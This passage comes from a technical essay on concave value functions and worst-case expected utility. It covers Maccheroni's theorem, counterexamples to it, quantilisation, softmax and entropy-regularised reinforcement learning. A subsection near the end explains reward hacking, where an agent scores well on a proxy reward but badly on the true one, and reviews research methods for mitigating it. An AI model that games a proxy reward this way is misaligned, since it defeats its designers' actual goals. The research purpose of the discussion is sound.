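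Many sets of utility functions produce the same V, because the lowest expected utility doesn't change after adding to a set the average of two members, the limit of a sequence of members, or a function that lies above a member. Only the largest of these sets meets the theorem's conditions, so the set in the theorem is unique. It contains every utility function whose expected value is never below V. For the tent, the lower of p and 1−p, it contains all pairs of nonnegative numbers u(X) and u(Y) that add up to at least 1. For the half-circle, it contains all pairs of positive numbers whose product is at least ¼.

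Requiring upper semicontinuity excludes some concave functions. For example, Mennen's concave function from the previous section, which assigns 0 to getting x for certain and 1 to every other lottery, is not a worst case over any set of utility functions. Every utility function in the set would have to give every other lottery an expected utility of at least 1. Expected utility is continuous, so each would also give x for certain at least 1, and the worst case there could not be 0.

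### When no utility function is the worst

Maccheroni's formula uses a minimum, which means that for each lottery some utility function in the set has an expected utility of exactly V. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023) show in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* that this can fail. They use the infimum instead, which is the highest number that none of the expected utilities falls below. For example, the numbers 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have an infimum of 0, although none of them is 0. They prove that V is the infimum of a set of expected utilities if and only if it is concave and upper semicontinuous. With finitely many outcomes, these two conditions also make V continuous.

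The half-circle already has the problem at p = 0, where Y is certain and V is 0. A utility function that gives exactly 0 there must have u(Y) = 0. To stay at or above V elsewhere, it must also satisfy p·u(X) ≥ √(p(1−p)), or

u(X) ≥ √((1−p)/p).

At p = 0.01 this requires u(X) to be at least 9.9, and at p = 0.0001 almost 100. No number is large enough for every p, because the half-circle is vertical at its ends. Utility functions can come as close to 0 as one likes at p = 0, but as they get closer, their values for X increase without limit.

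This example doesn't contradict Maccheroni's theorem, because his axioms require a best outcome. On the half-circle, getting X for certain and getting Y for certain are the two worst lotteries, so neither outcome is the best one his axioms require. If there are only two outcomes and one is best, every lottery is a mixture of the best outcome and the other one, and his axioms lead to ordinary expected utility. A counterexample to his theorem therefore needs at least three outcomes.

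Corrao and colleagues construct one that they call the snowcone. Consider a circle that touches the two edges of the triangle meeting at H, the corner that represents the best outcome. The two points of contact divide the circle into two arcs, and the arc farther from H is one indifference curve. The others are larger and smaller copies of this arc, scaled from H. Each arc and the two edges form the outline of a snow cone.

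They give V in polar coordinates, but the formula simplifies. If p and q are the chances of the other two outcomes, X and Y, then, apart from the choice of unit,

V = √(2pq) − p − q.

V is concave because √(pq) is the geometric mean of two linear functions and the other terms are linear. H is worth 0, and every other lottery is worth less. Mixing a lottery with H multiplies p, q and V by the same factor, so independence holds for such mixtures. V therefore satisfies all of Maccheroni's axioms.

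A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of X and H otherwise is worth −0.2. Suppose some utility function gives this lottery exactly −0.2 and is nowhere below V.

1. On the edge between H and X, V is the straight line −p. The utility function must match it, so u(H) = 0 and u(X) = −1.
2. Move a small chance q from H to Y. Expected utility becomes −0.2 + q·u(Y), and V becomes √(0.4q) − 0.2 − q.
3. Expected utility must not be below V, so u(Y) must be at least √(0.4/q) − 1. For q = 0.001 that is 19, and for q = 0.00001 it is 199.

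As with the half-circle, no number is large enough. Rescaling fixes the half-circle, since the tent ranks lotteries in the same way and is the minimum of two expected utilities, but the snowcone fails because of how it ranks lotteries. Starting from the same lottery, the agent would accept about 2 extra percentage points of X, taken from H, in return for 0.1 percentage points of Y, a rate of 20 to 1. For 0.001 percentage points of Y, it would accept about 0.2 percentage points of X, a rate of 200 to 1. The rate keeps rising as the amounts shrink, whereas a utility function that ranks H above X has only one rate of exchange. Rescaling V does not change the rates at which the agent trades, so no representation of these preferences is a minimum of expected utilities.

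Corrao and colleagues attribute Maccheroni's error to his applying the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees separating planes, to functions that can take infinite values. Their example also contradicts Machina's 1984 theorem, the counterpart of Maccheroni's for convex value functions. In an earlier draft, they made the same criticism of a 2019 theorem by Alex Frankel and Emir Kamenica on measuring uncertainty. They later dropped it, noting that Frankel and Kamenica's minimum includes linear functions with infinite values. Allowing infinite utilities does fix the problem with the half-circle. If u(Y) = 0 and u(X) is infinite, getting Y for certain is worth 0, provided that zero times infinity counts as zero.

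The correction leaves the agent's choices unchanged, since the infimum ranks lotteries as V does. But there isn't always a utility function that the agent is guarding against, even when the outcome is certain, because every certain outcome is a corner of the triangle. Corrao and colleagues prove that V is a minimum of expected utilities if and only if it has a local utility at every lottery. They know of no axioms equivalent to this condition, although several stronger sets of axioms guarantee it.

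The half-circle is also a counterexample to a conjecture by Diffractor. Call a utility function in the set minimal if no other member lies at or below it everywhere. The conjecture is that V is continuous exactly when the closure of the set of minimal functions is compact. With finitely many outcomes, compactness would mean that the minimal functions' values stay within fixed bounds. The half-circle is continuous, but its minimal functions are all the positive pairs with a product of exactly ¼, so u(X) can be arbitrarily large. In the finite case, bounded minimal functions correspond to a V with bounded slopes, which is a stronger condition than continuity.

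### The utility functions behind a geometric mean

Diffractor proved that a geometric mean of nonnegative utility functions is an infrafunction but did not know which utility functions its set contains. For two functions u₁ and u₂, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the answer. Let a and b be the expected utilities of a lottery under u₁ and u₂. Then

√(ab) = the infimum of (ta + b/t)/2 over all t > 0.

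1. The square of √(ta) − √(b/t) is never negative. Multiplying it out gives ta + b/t ≥ 2√(ab), so no value of t brings the right-hand side below √(ab).
2. If a and b are both positive, t = √(b/a) makes the two sides equal.
3. If a is 0 and b is positive, the right-hand side is b/(2t). It approaches 0 as t grows but never reaches it.

For each t, (ta + b/t)/2 is the lottery's expected utility under the function (tu₁ + u₂/t)/2, so the geometric mean is a worst case over all these functions. In the half-circle example, u₁ is nonzero only at X and u₂ only at Y. Setting t = 2 then gives u(X) = 1 and u(Y) = 0.25, and the expected utility under this function is the line tangent to the half-circle at a 20 per cent chance of X. If neither u₁ nor u₂ is zero everywhere, Diffractor's full set contains every continuous function that is at least su₁ + ru₂ everywhere, for some positive s and r with sr ≥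 ¼.

The same argument works for any finite number of utility functions and for unequal weights. Let the expected utilities be a₁, …, aₙ, with positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Then

a₁^w₁ · … · aₙ^wₙ = the infimum of w₁t₁a₁ + … + wₙtₙaₙ,

where the tᵢ range over all positive numbers for which t₁^w₁ · … · tₙ^wₙ = 1. The weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the sum is at least the product of the (tᵢaᵢ)^wᵢ. The condition on the tᵢ makes that product equal to the geometric mean. If every aᵢ is positive, choosing each tᵢ so that all the tᵢaᵢ are equal attains it.

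The minimum, the average and the geometric mean of a and b can each be described using an opponent who sees the lottery and then chooses weights on a and b to make their weighted sum as low as possible. The three differ in which weights are allowed. If the weights must add up to 1, the opponent puts all the weight on the smaller number, which gives the minimum. If the weights are fixed at ½ each, the result is the ordinary average. For the geometric mean, which Nash bargaining maximises, the product of the weights must be ¼. The opponent can then double the weight on one function only by halving the weight on the other, so both functions always get some weight.

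### Preferences that are only quasi-concave

Some quasi-concave preferences have no concave value function, so no set of utility functions represents them as a plain worst case. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, shows that a worst case over distorted expected utilities still does. With finitely many outcomes, the preferences need only be complete, transitive, quasi-concave and continuous along lines. They then have the form

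V(L) = the infimum of U(E[v(x)], v) over utility functions v,

where U never decreases when the expected utility E[v(x)] rises. Each v thus supplies an expected utility, and U converts it to a common scale.

One can construct U from any value function V that represents the preferences and is continuous along lines. Let U(t, v) be the least upper bound of V over all lotteries whose expected utility under v is at most t.

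1. Take a lottery A and set t to its expected utility under v. A is one of the lotteries that U(t, v) covers, so U(t, v) is at least V(A) for every v.
2. The lotteries whose value exceeds V(A) by some small amount or more form a convex set that does not contain A. A straight line separates A from this set, and it corresponds to a utility function v under which every lottery in the set has a higher expected utility than A.
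3. For that v, U(t, v) exceeds V(A) by at most the small amount. Since the amount can be as small as one likes, the infimum over all v is V(A).

Writing a concave V as a worst case requires planes that rest on its surface, whereas a quasi-concave V requires only lines that touch its indifference curves. For instance, Garrabrant's single-peaked counterexample from the previous section is the lower of two distorted expected utilities. One follows V as the chance of X rises, until V peaks, and then stays flat. The other does the same as the chance of Y rises, starting from the other end.

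Several of the theories in earlier sections are special cases of this formula. They differ in which utility functions they include and in how U converts expected utility into a value. U is infinite for any utility function a theory excludes, so that function never gives the lowest value.

| Theory | Functions that count | U(t, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one | t |
| Maccheroni | a set with equal values for the best outcome | t |
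| Concave, upper-semicontinuous V | a set with equal values for some chosen outcome | t plus a constant for each v |
| Cautious expected utility | a set of functions increasing in money | v⁻¹(t), the certainty equivalent |

Cerreia-Vioglio's restatement of Maccheroni's model uses an infimum in place of the minimum, so the snowcone does not contradict it.

### When the agent chooses later

Machina's 1984 model reverses the direction of the worst case. An agent first takes a lottery and then, before learning the outcome, chooses an action y whose payoff depends on the outcome. Even if the agent maximises expected utility over outcomes and actions together, its value for the lottery alone is

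V(L) = the maximum of E[u(x, y)] over the available actions y.

V is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex and the agent is often mixture-averse. Suppose you will get either a beach holiday or a mountain holiday, and you must pack for one of them before you know which. The holiday is worth 1 if you packed for it and 0 otherwise. If the chance of the beach is p, the lottery is worth max{p, 1−p}. This is the first section's example of mixture aversion, and here you dislike the mixture because it interferes with planning.

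If someone who wants to spoil your holiday packs the bag instead, the lottery is worth min{p, 1−p}, which is the tent function. Each certain holiday is now worth 0, because the packer knows which one to spoil, and the coin flip is worth 0.5. The mixture helps only if the packer knows the odds but not the result. If the packer could wait until the coin had landed, the value would always be 0. If the packer had to pack before seeing the odds, your utility function would be fixed and you would have no reason to randomise.

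Machina also claimed the converse, that every continuous convex V arises from a choice of this kind, with some action attaining the maximum for each lottery. The upside-down snowcone is a counterexample. A simpler one, an upside-down half-circle, also works because Machina's theorem does not require a best outcome. Let m be a lottery's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. The function −√(m(1−m)) is continuous and convex, but no best action exists when the payoff is certain to be 0. Replacing the maximum with a supremum makes the theorem true.

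### What does the set mean?

The agent's choices do not by themselves show that the set lists the utility functions the agent thinks might be correct, because changing the scale of V changes the set. Two functions are enough for the tent, but the half-circle, which describes the same choices, needs infinitely many, including one with u(X) = 100 and u(Y) = 0.0025.

The size of the set doesn't measure doubt either. Take an expected-utility maximiser with a positive utility function u, and let V be the square root of expected utility. By the formula for geometric means, with 1 in place of b, V is the worst case over all functions of the form (tu + 1/t)/2 with t > 0. There are infinitely many of these functions, but they all rank lotteries as u does, so the agent has no doubt about how to rank them.

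The set of comparisons on which all the utility functions agree does not depend on the scale. Cerreia-Vioglio identifies these comparisons from the preferences alone. A is robustly at least as good as B if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C for every lottery C and every p above 0 and up to 1, so that mixing never reverses the ranking. With finitely many outcomes and continuous, quasi-concave preferences, there is a set W of utility functions such that A is robustly at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in W. The worst-case formula can be written using only the functions in W.

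*Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) connects this with Machina's work. If V is smooth enough, the robust comparisons are exactly those on which all the local utilities agree. A smooth rescaling g(V) with positive slope multiplies the local utility at each lottery by g′(V) and adds a constant, which leaves the ranking by that local utility unchanged. Rescaling can therefore change the values of all the local utilities without changing the comparisons on which they agree.

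Cerreia-Vioglio interprets the robust comparisons as the judgments the agent is sure of. They leave many pairs of lotteries unranked, and a cautious agent that has to choose anyway ranks those pairs by the worst case. He suggests several things the agent might be unsure of, including the value of the outcomes, its own future tastes and its degree of risk aversion. For example, an environmental policy may have predictable results whose economic value is unclear. We can't infer from preferences alone which of these the agent is unsure of, or whether it is unsure of anything. The gambler who likes variance satisfies the same formula, and that liking explains the gambler's choices just as well as uncertainty does.

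Interpreting the utility functions as possible future tastes also requires more than a list of those tastes. Suppose the agent chooses a menu of lotteries today and will pick one of them tomorrow, once it knows its tastes. Cerreia-Vioglio proves that if the menu is closed and contains all mixtures of its lotteries, two ways of valuing it agree. The first takes the highest worst-case value of any lottery on the menu. The second finds the best lottery for each taste, then takes the lowest of the resulting values. For the tent and the menu of all lotteries between X and Y, the first method gives 0.5. If the only possible tastes are the tent's two functions, however, the second gives 1, because the menu contains the best lottery for each taste. To make the methods agree, the set of tastes must also contain the average of the two functions, which gives every lottery 0.5. Adding this average never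 changes V, but it means that the agent prepares for a future in which it is indifferent between X and Y.

The set of utility functions has a clearer meaning when someone specifies it first and derives V from it. For example, a designer who suspects that a recorded utility function contains errors of limited size can collect every function that might be the true one and have the agent maximise the worst case over them. Diffractor's main example does this. With a suitable limit on the errors, the best response is quantilisation, choosing at random among the better actions of a trusted distribution.

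## Can a concave value function hedge against having the wrong goal?

A concave value function can hedge against having the wrong goal if the agent wants a guarantee that holds whichever goal in some set is right. A lottery can then be the best choice, because in expectation it scores tolerably well on every goal in the set. An agent that assigns probabilities to the possible goals and averages over them has no such reason to randomise, however unsure it is.

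### Averaging the goals

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to u₁ being the right utility function and 0.4 to u₂, and both measure value on the same scale. The natural Bayesian value of a lottery is

0.6·E[u₁] + 0.4·E[u₂] = E[0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂].

The right-hand side is the expectation of a single utility function, the weighted average of the two. The agent is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and never strictly prefers a mixture to both its parts. If u₁ gives X the value 1 and Y the value 0, and u₂ does the reverse, then X is worth 0.6, Y is worth 0.4 and a fair coin flip between them is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses X.

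This agent can still hedge by choosing a compromise outcome. If both functions give Z the value 0.7, it takes Z. Changing the scale can also change its choice. If a unit of u₂ counts as much as three units of u₁, Y is worth 1.2 and the agent takes Y, again with certainty. Doubt about the goal affects which outcome the agent picks, but gives it no reason to randomize.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, an essay on randomness in machine learning, expresses a similar suspicion about algorithms. If adding randomness seems to improve an algorithm, either the unrandomised version was doing something stupid or the randomised version has a hidden disadvantage. The essay recommends looking for something peculiar in the mathematics. In hedging by lottery, the peculiarity is an adversary who knows the lottery's odds but not its result.

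### When does the adversary choose?

Let u₁ give X the value 1 and Y the value 0, and let u₂ give X the value 0 and Y the value ½. The agent tosses a biased coin that selects X with probability p and Y otherwise. An adversary who wants the agent to score badly sees p and decides which function counts before the coin lands. The lottery's value is therefore min{p, (1−p)/2}, which reaches its maximum of ⅓ at p = ⅓, while X and Y are each worth 0 when certain. As with the spoiled holiday in the previous section, the agent would have no reason to randomise if the adversary acted before seeing p or after the coin landed.

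In reality, which goal is right does not depend on the odds. The adversary is a device for calculating a guarantee, in this case that the agent's expected score is at least ⅓ under either function. The actual score can still be lower. If u₂ is right, there is a one in three chance that the coin selects X and the agent scores 0.

The guarantee also usually means giving up expected value. The lottery has an expected value of ⅓ whatever probabilities one gives to u₁ and u₂, while a Bayesian who gives u₁ a probability of 0.6 could get 0.6 by taking X. The lottery is optimal only for a Bayesian who gives u₁ a probability of exactly ⅓, and this Bayesian is indifferent between X, Y and every mixture of them.

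Imagining an adversary is better justified when an agent optimises a flawed score. An agent that picks the action with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high, since overestimating an action's value moves it up the ranking. Because the agent's choice depends on the errors in this way, the result is similar to facing an adversary, even though the errors don't react to the agent.

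### Errors of limited size

Diffractor's 2023 theorem about this problem covers a whole family of assumptions about the errors. Let f be the recorded utility of each action, and let g be its true utility. A reference distribution ν gives the probability of each action under some trusted behaviour, such as what a person would do. For a number p between 1 and infinity, define the size of an error h as

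‖h‖ₚ = (Σ νᵢ|hᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

For p = 1 this is the average absolute error under ν, for p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, and for p = ∞ it is the largest error on any action that ν can produce. The agent knows only that ‖f − g‖ₚ is at most ε. The functions g that meet this condition form what mathematicians call an Lᵖ ball around f. The theorem gives the worst-case value of choosing an action from a lottery μ:

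V(μ) = μ(f) − ε‖dμ/dν‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here μ(f) is the expected recorded utility, and dμ/dν is the ratio μᵢ/νᵢ, which measures how much likelier the agent makes an action than ν does. With finitely many actions the proof is short:

1. Let e = f − g be the amount by which the record overstates each action. The expected true utility is μ(f) minus the average of e under μ.
2. That average is Σ μᵢeᵢ = Σ νᵢ(μᵢ/νᵢ)eᵢ.
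3. By Hölder's inequality, this sum is at most ‖μ/ν‖_q·‖e‖ₚ, and so at most ε‖μ/ν‖_q. Some pattern of errors reaches this limit.

If μ gives any probability to an action that ν never produces, the limit on the errors does not restrict g for that action, so the worst case is minus infinity.

Take ten actions with recorded utilities from 1 to 10, which ν makes equally likely, and let p = 1 and ε = 0.8. With p = 1, the penalty is ε times the largest ratio μᵢ/νᵢ. If the agent chooses uniformly among the best k actions, their average recorded utility is 10.5 − k/2 and each is 10/k times as likely as under ν. The value is therefore

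10.5 − k/2 − 8/k.

This is 2 for k = 1, 5.5 for k = 2, about 6.33 for k = 3, 6.5 for k = 4 and 6.4 for k = 5. Copying ν, with k = 10, gives 4.7. The best of these choices is a uniform lottery over the top four actions. An average error of 0.8 over ten equally likely actions allows an error of 8 on one of them. If the agent always took the top action, that error could reduce the action's true utility from 10 to 2. Under the four-action lottery, the same error lowers expected true utility by only 2.

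No other lottery can guarantee more either. Suppose the top four actions each have a true utility of 6.5. The record then overstates them by 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. These errors add up to 8, so they average exactly 0.8 over the ten actions. No action is then worth more than 6.5, so no lottery can guarantee more than that.

The same argument works for every p. The guaranteed value b is the level to which errors of total size ε can lower the utility of every action above it, so ‖max(f − b, 0)‖ₚ = ε. By Diffractor's theorem, the best lottery gives each action a probability proportional to νᵢ·max(fᵢ − b, 0)^(p−1). The agent therefore never takes an action whose recorded utility is below b. When p = 1, the actions above b keep their relative probabilities under ν, and when p is larger, the agent more strongly favours the actions with the highest recorded utility.

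| p | Limit on the errors in the example | Best lottery | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | average at most 0.8 | 25% on each of the top four | 6.5 |
| 2 | root-mean-square at most 0.8 | 61%, 33% and 6% on the top three | 7.79 |
| ∞ | no error above 0.8 | the top action for certain | 9.2 |

The guaranteed value rises with p because the assumption about the errors becomes stronger. If the average error is 0.8, one error could be 8, but if the root-mean-square error is 0.8, no error can exceed about 2.5. When no error can exceed 0.8, the agent subtracts 0.8 from every action's value and maximises as usual, but only among actions that ν can produce.

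### Quantilisation

Diffractor credits the case p = 1 to earlier work by Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the rule as choosing at random from the top n per cent of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. Taylor called an agent that follows this rule a quantiliser. If the base distribution describes human actions, the agent is a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

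Taylor's guarantee concerns an unknown cost that the utility function leaves out. If the agent picks from the top tenth of the base distribution, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as before, so the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. If it picks from the top hundredth, the factor is 100. Quantilising is also optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost. The agent in the example picks from the top 40 per cent, so its factor is 2.5, and if the average error under the base distribution is 0.8, its expected cost is at most 2.

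*Explained simply quantilizers* describes the percentage as adjustable according to one's risk tolerance. The L¹ result ties the percentage to the average error under ν, which is easier to argue about. In the example, the agent should maximise if ε is below 0.1 and copy ν if ε is above 4.5.

A factor of 10 is reassuring only if the base distribution is safe enough. MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on this distribution, and that Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly when typical actions have very high or very low expected utility. They also behave poorly in repeated games. Picking from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. If the harm comes from the sequence as a whole, a bound of that size is useless. If each step causes separate harm and the harms add up, the factor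 of 10 still applies to the total.

### Which doubts lead to softmax?

A common way to randomise is softmax, which chooses option i with probability proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Diffractor did not know which uncertainty about the utility function would make an agent behave this way, but a standard fact about entropy gives an answer.

Softmax maximises E[u] + τH(μ), where H(μ) = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ is the entropy of the lottery, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability qᵢ for each option.

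1. The average of −log qᵢ under μ is never less than H(μ), and it equals H(μ) when the forecast q is the same as μ.
2. Hence E[u] + τH(μ) = the minimum over forecasts q of E[uᵢ − τ log qᵢ].

Each forecast defines one utility function, uᵢ − τ log qᵢ, so the worst case over forecasts is a worst case over utility functions. Suppose τ = 1 and two options have utilities 1 and 0. Softmax gives the better one probability 0.73. A forecast of 0.73 and 0.27 adds 0.31 to the better option and 1.31 to the worse one, so both are worth 1.31 and the agent has no reason to move away from its lottery.

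The set expresses a strange kind of doubt about u. Because −log q is never negative, every function in the set is at least as high as u, and when there is more than one option, u itself is not in the set. The agent is pessimistic only about how large its bonuses will be, so it does not guard against u overstating the value of something, which was the purpose of the hedge.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove this problem by measuring randomness relative to a reference distribution. The agent maximises E[u] − τ·KL(μ‖ν), where KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μᵢ log(μᵢ/νᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far μ departs from ν. The adversary can now lower the utility of each option by Δᵢ, subject to

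Σ νᵢe^(Δᵢ/τ) ≤ 1,

and a negative Δᵢ is an increase. To lower some utilities, the adversary must raise others. In the example with two options, a uniform ν leads to the same choice as before, but the adversary lowers the better option from 1 to 0.62 and raises the worse one from 0 to 0.62. The guaranteed value is 0.62, below the utility of the better option, as one would expect from a hedge.

With a uniform ν, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so you can't tell from an agent's choices between lotteries which one it has. Only the second describes a guard against overstatement. The reference distribution also solves perturbed utility's problem with identical options, because adding a copy of an option changes nothing if the two copies split the original's reference probability.

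The choice of penalty makes a large difference for rare actions. If an action has reference probability νᵢ, the adversary can lower its utility by at most ε/νᵢ in the L¹ case, ε/√νᵢ in the L² case and τ·log(1/νᵢ) in the KL case. For an action with a reference probability of one in a million, these limits are 1,000,000ε, 1,000ε and about 14τ. If all other actions have a utility of 0, an agent with the KL penalty, which chooses by softmax, picks this action half the time when its recorded utility is about 14τ, and almost always when it is much higher. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent never gives it more than one chance in 10,000. Softmax therefore offers little protection if the recorded utilities of rare actions can be badly wrong.

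### Randomness in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy for choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Practitioners added it for several reasons, including better exploration, and suspected that it also made policies more robust. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) showed that the resulting policy performs best in the worst case over a set of reward functions. This extends an older result about prediction, that the distribution with the most entropy minimizes the worst-case logarithmic loss.

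Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), proved a duality that covers penalties besides entropy. Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), extended the analysis to changes in how the environment responds to actions. In their experiments, simple maximum-entropy algorithms were competitive with methods designed to withstand an adversary, and sometimes better. They acknowledge that someone still has to choose the size of the entropy bonus, and that the set of rewards it protects against is not always simple.

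Eysenbach and Levine also concluded that a larger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to the missing reference distribution. When they include it, a larger penalty protects against a larger set of rewards but lowers the guaranteed score. They illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid, gains 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. Under the best policy, these changes make the agent indifferent between its actions. The same happened in the ten-action example, where the worst errors reduced the top four actions to 6.5 each.

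### Doubt or a taste for surprise?

The forecaster in the softmax formula resembles a model of people who like suspense. In *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters* (Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2026), the value of a lottery is

V(L) = E[v(x)] + the minimum over forecasts y of E[σ(x, y)].

The function v gives the value of each outcome when it is certain, and σ measures how wrong the forecast y was. The agent enjoys being hard to predict. In the paper's example, a sports fan gets 1 if the favourite team wins and −1 if it loses, and σ is γ times the squared error of the forecast. If the team wins with probability p, the match is worth

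2p − 1 + 4γp(1−p).

When γ = 1, the fan most prefers that the team have a 75 per cent chance of winning. When γ is ½ or less, the fan most prefers a guaranteed win.

Corrao and colleagues prove that a value function has this form exactly when one can choose a local utility for it at every lottery so that these utilities change continuously with the lottery. They also show that a lottery is optimal exactly when it maximises expected utility under its own local utility. So in the sports example, winning and losing are equally good under the local utility at p = 0.75.

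Some of the value functions in this section meet the condition, including the L² penalty when there are finitely many actions and ν gives each a positive probability. As with the gambler who likes variance, two descriptions fit the agent's choices. It may be guarding against errors in f, as a cautious designer intended, or it may enjoy surprise and have a low v for each certain action. Under the second description, v in the ten-action example would be about 7.5 for the top action, and suspense would raise the value of the best lottery to 7.79.

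The L¹ penalty does not meet the condition, because its value function has kinks where the action with the largest ratio changes. Entropy also fails the condition, even though softmax has a forecaster. Its slope is infinite where an option has probability zero, like the half-circle's slope at its ends, and the forecaster's error there has no upper limit.

### Rewards that only correlate with the goal

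Recent work on reward hacking uses penalties close to the L² case. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a 2025 framework by Laidlaw and colleagues. Its main assumption is that, in the situations a trusted reference policy encounters, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², where

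χ² = Σ (μᵢ − νᵢ)²/νᵢ

measures how far the new policy's behaviour μ departs from the reference policy's behaviour ν. In a sequential problem, μᵢ and νᵢ are how often each policy takes a given action in a given situation, with later steps counting for less. The L² penalty from Diffractor's theorem is ε√(1 + χ²), so the two are closely related.

Liu and colleagues instead calculate the worst case over every reward with the assumed correlation. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the true reward is r·R + √(1−r²)·Z, where R is the proxy and Z is uncorrelated with it. The adversary controls only Z. The guaranteed reward is then

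r·E[R] − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − E[R]²),

where E[R] is the new policy's average proxy reward. The subtraction of E[R]² under the root is an important difference from the earlier penalty. It gives the agent credit for the part of its departure from ν that follows the proxy, where the correlation provides some assurance.

In the ten-action example, let the recorded utilities be the proxy and let r = 0.8. In the worst case, always taking the top action scores 0.28 standard deviations below the reference policy, so even a correlation of 0.8 does not rule out reward hacking. Choosing each action with probability proportional to one less than its recorded utility guarantees a score 0.51 standard deviations above the reference policy. The second term vanishes for this lottery because each action's probability is a linear function of its proxy value.

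In experiments across five environments, the method of Liu and colleagues consistently had higher worst-case returns than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, as a method that trains for the worst case is expected to. Its average reward was also higher and less variable over a large range of correlations, which is stronger evidence that it is useful. The designer still has to supply r without seeing the true reward, and the guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy.

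### Where does the bound come from?

Every guarantee in this section assumes a limit on the errors, and none of the theorems proves that the limit holds. *When to use quantilization* explains that some assumption is unavoidable because an unrestricted adversary could defeat any strategy. It therefore assumes that the true reward is reasonably well-behaved on the actions the teacher demonstrates, since a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

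An advantage of this assumption is that it concerns trusted behaviour, which people can observe, rather than the unusual actions a maximiser would find. A moderate mistake about ε also does limited damage. If the average error in the ten-action example is really 1.6, twice what the agent assumed, the agent's lottery still guarantees 4.5, compared with a best possible guarantee of about 4.83. The maximiser's worst case falls to −6.

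However, observation is a poor way to detect rare disasters, and finding out whether the trusted behaviour is safe may require running it long enough to see one. Suppose one action in 10,000 has an error of 8,000. This adds 0.8 to the average error, as much as the whole allowance in the example, but there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 observations would not include the action.

The L¹ condition limits the average absolute error. If one limits only the average net error, in which overstatements and understatements can cancel, the only lottery with a guarantee is ν itself. Suppose the record overstates action 10 by a million and understates action 1 by the same amount. The net error under ν is zero, but any lottery that makes action 10 more likely than action 1 can lose any amount if such errors are large enough. Someone who wants the agent to improve on the trusted behaviour therefore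 has to rule out large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms.

### How pessimistic is the worst case?

The L¹ agent prepares for errors that affect exactly the actions it chooses. If errors are unrelated to how it ranks actions, this is too cautious, and an agent with good probabilities for the possible errors would do better on average. The Bayesian objection therefore fully applies whenever such probabilities are available. Planning for the worst case is more attractive when they are unavailable, or when a small mistake in them would lead a powerful optimiser to a disastrous action.

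Shrinking the set can reduce the pessimism. Liu and colleagues do this in a second method by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The adversary can then change only the weights, which rules out many implausible rewards. The designer can also use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

An agent can also average over the worst part of the probability instead of considering only the worst function. In the earlier example, the agent gives u₁, which values only X, a probability of 0.6 and u₂, which values only Y, a probability of 0.4. Suppose it ranks the functions by how well a lottery does under them and averages over the worst half of the probability. X for certain is then worth 0.2, because u₂ makes up four-fifths of that half and gives X nothing. A fair coin toss between X and Y is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses the toss.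 If it averages over the worst 90 per cent instead, X is worth about 0.56 and the agent chooses X. The switch occurs at 80 per cent. This value function is concave for every percentage, and at 100 per cent it equals the Bayesian average. Hedging by lottery therefore doesn't require complete pessimism, but mild pessimism may not be enough.

### Is the coin necessary?

In a single choice between indivisible actions, only randomizing achieves this guarantee under the L¹ condition, though it can seem wrong for an agent's caution to depend on a random number. In the example, a deterministic agent makes some action ten times as likely as ν does, and the error on that action can be 8. Always choosing the fourth-best action may look moderate, but its worst case is 7 − 8 = −1, which is lower than the worst case of 2 for always choosing the best.

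Randomising helps only because it spreads the agent's choice over several actions, which the agent can also do in other ways. If the same decision recurs with the same errors, and utilities add up across decisions, the agent can take the top four actions in turn and average at least 6.5 per decision. If the actions are projects whose returns are proportional to the money spent, it can give each of the four a quarter of its budget. Where it is possible, dividing the budget is a better hedge than the lottery because it guarantees at least 6.5. With the lottery, an error of 8 on the top action still leaves a one in four chance that the agent ends up with 2.

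## Can a concave value function express a compromise between goals?

Yes, but the compromise divides the chances of success between the goals. A value function that multiplies expected utilities instead of adding them often prefers a lottery between two goals to giving either one everything. However, it assigns the same value to a coin toss over which goal is fully achieved as to an option that half achieves both. Several objections to it come from this.

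The hedging agent in the previous section thought that one goal was right but did not know which. In a compromise, every goal counts, because the goals belong to different people or to different sides of one person.

### The geometric mean of several goals

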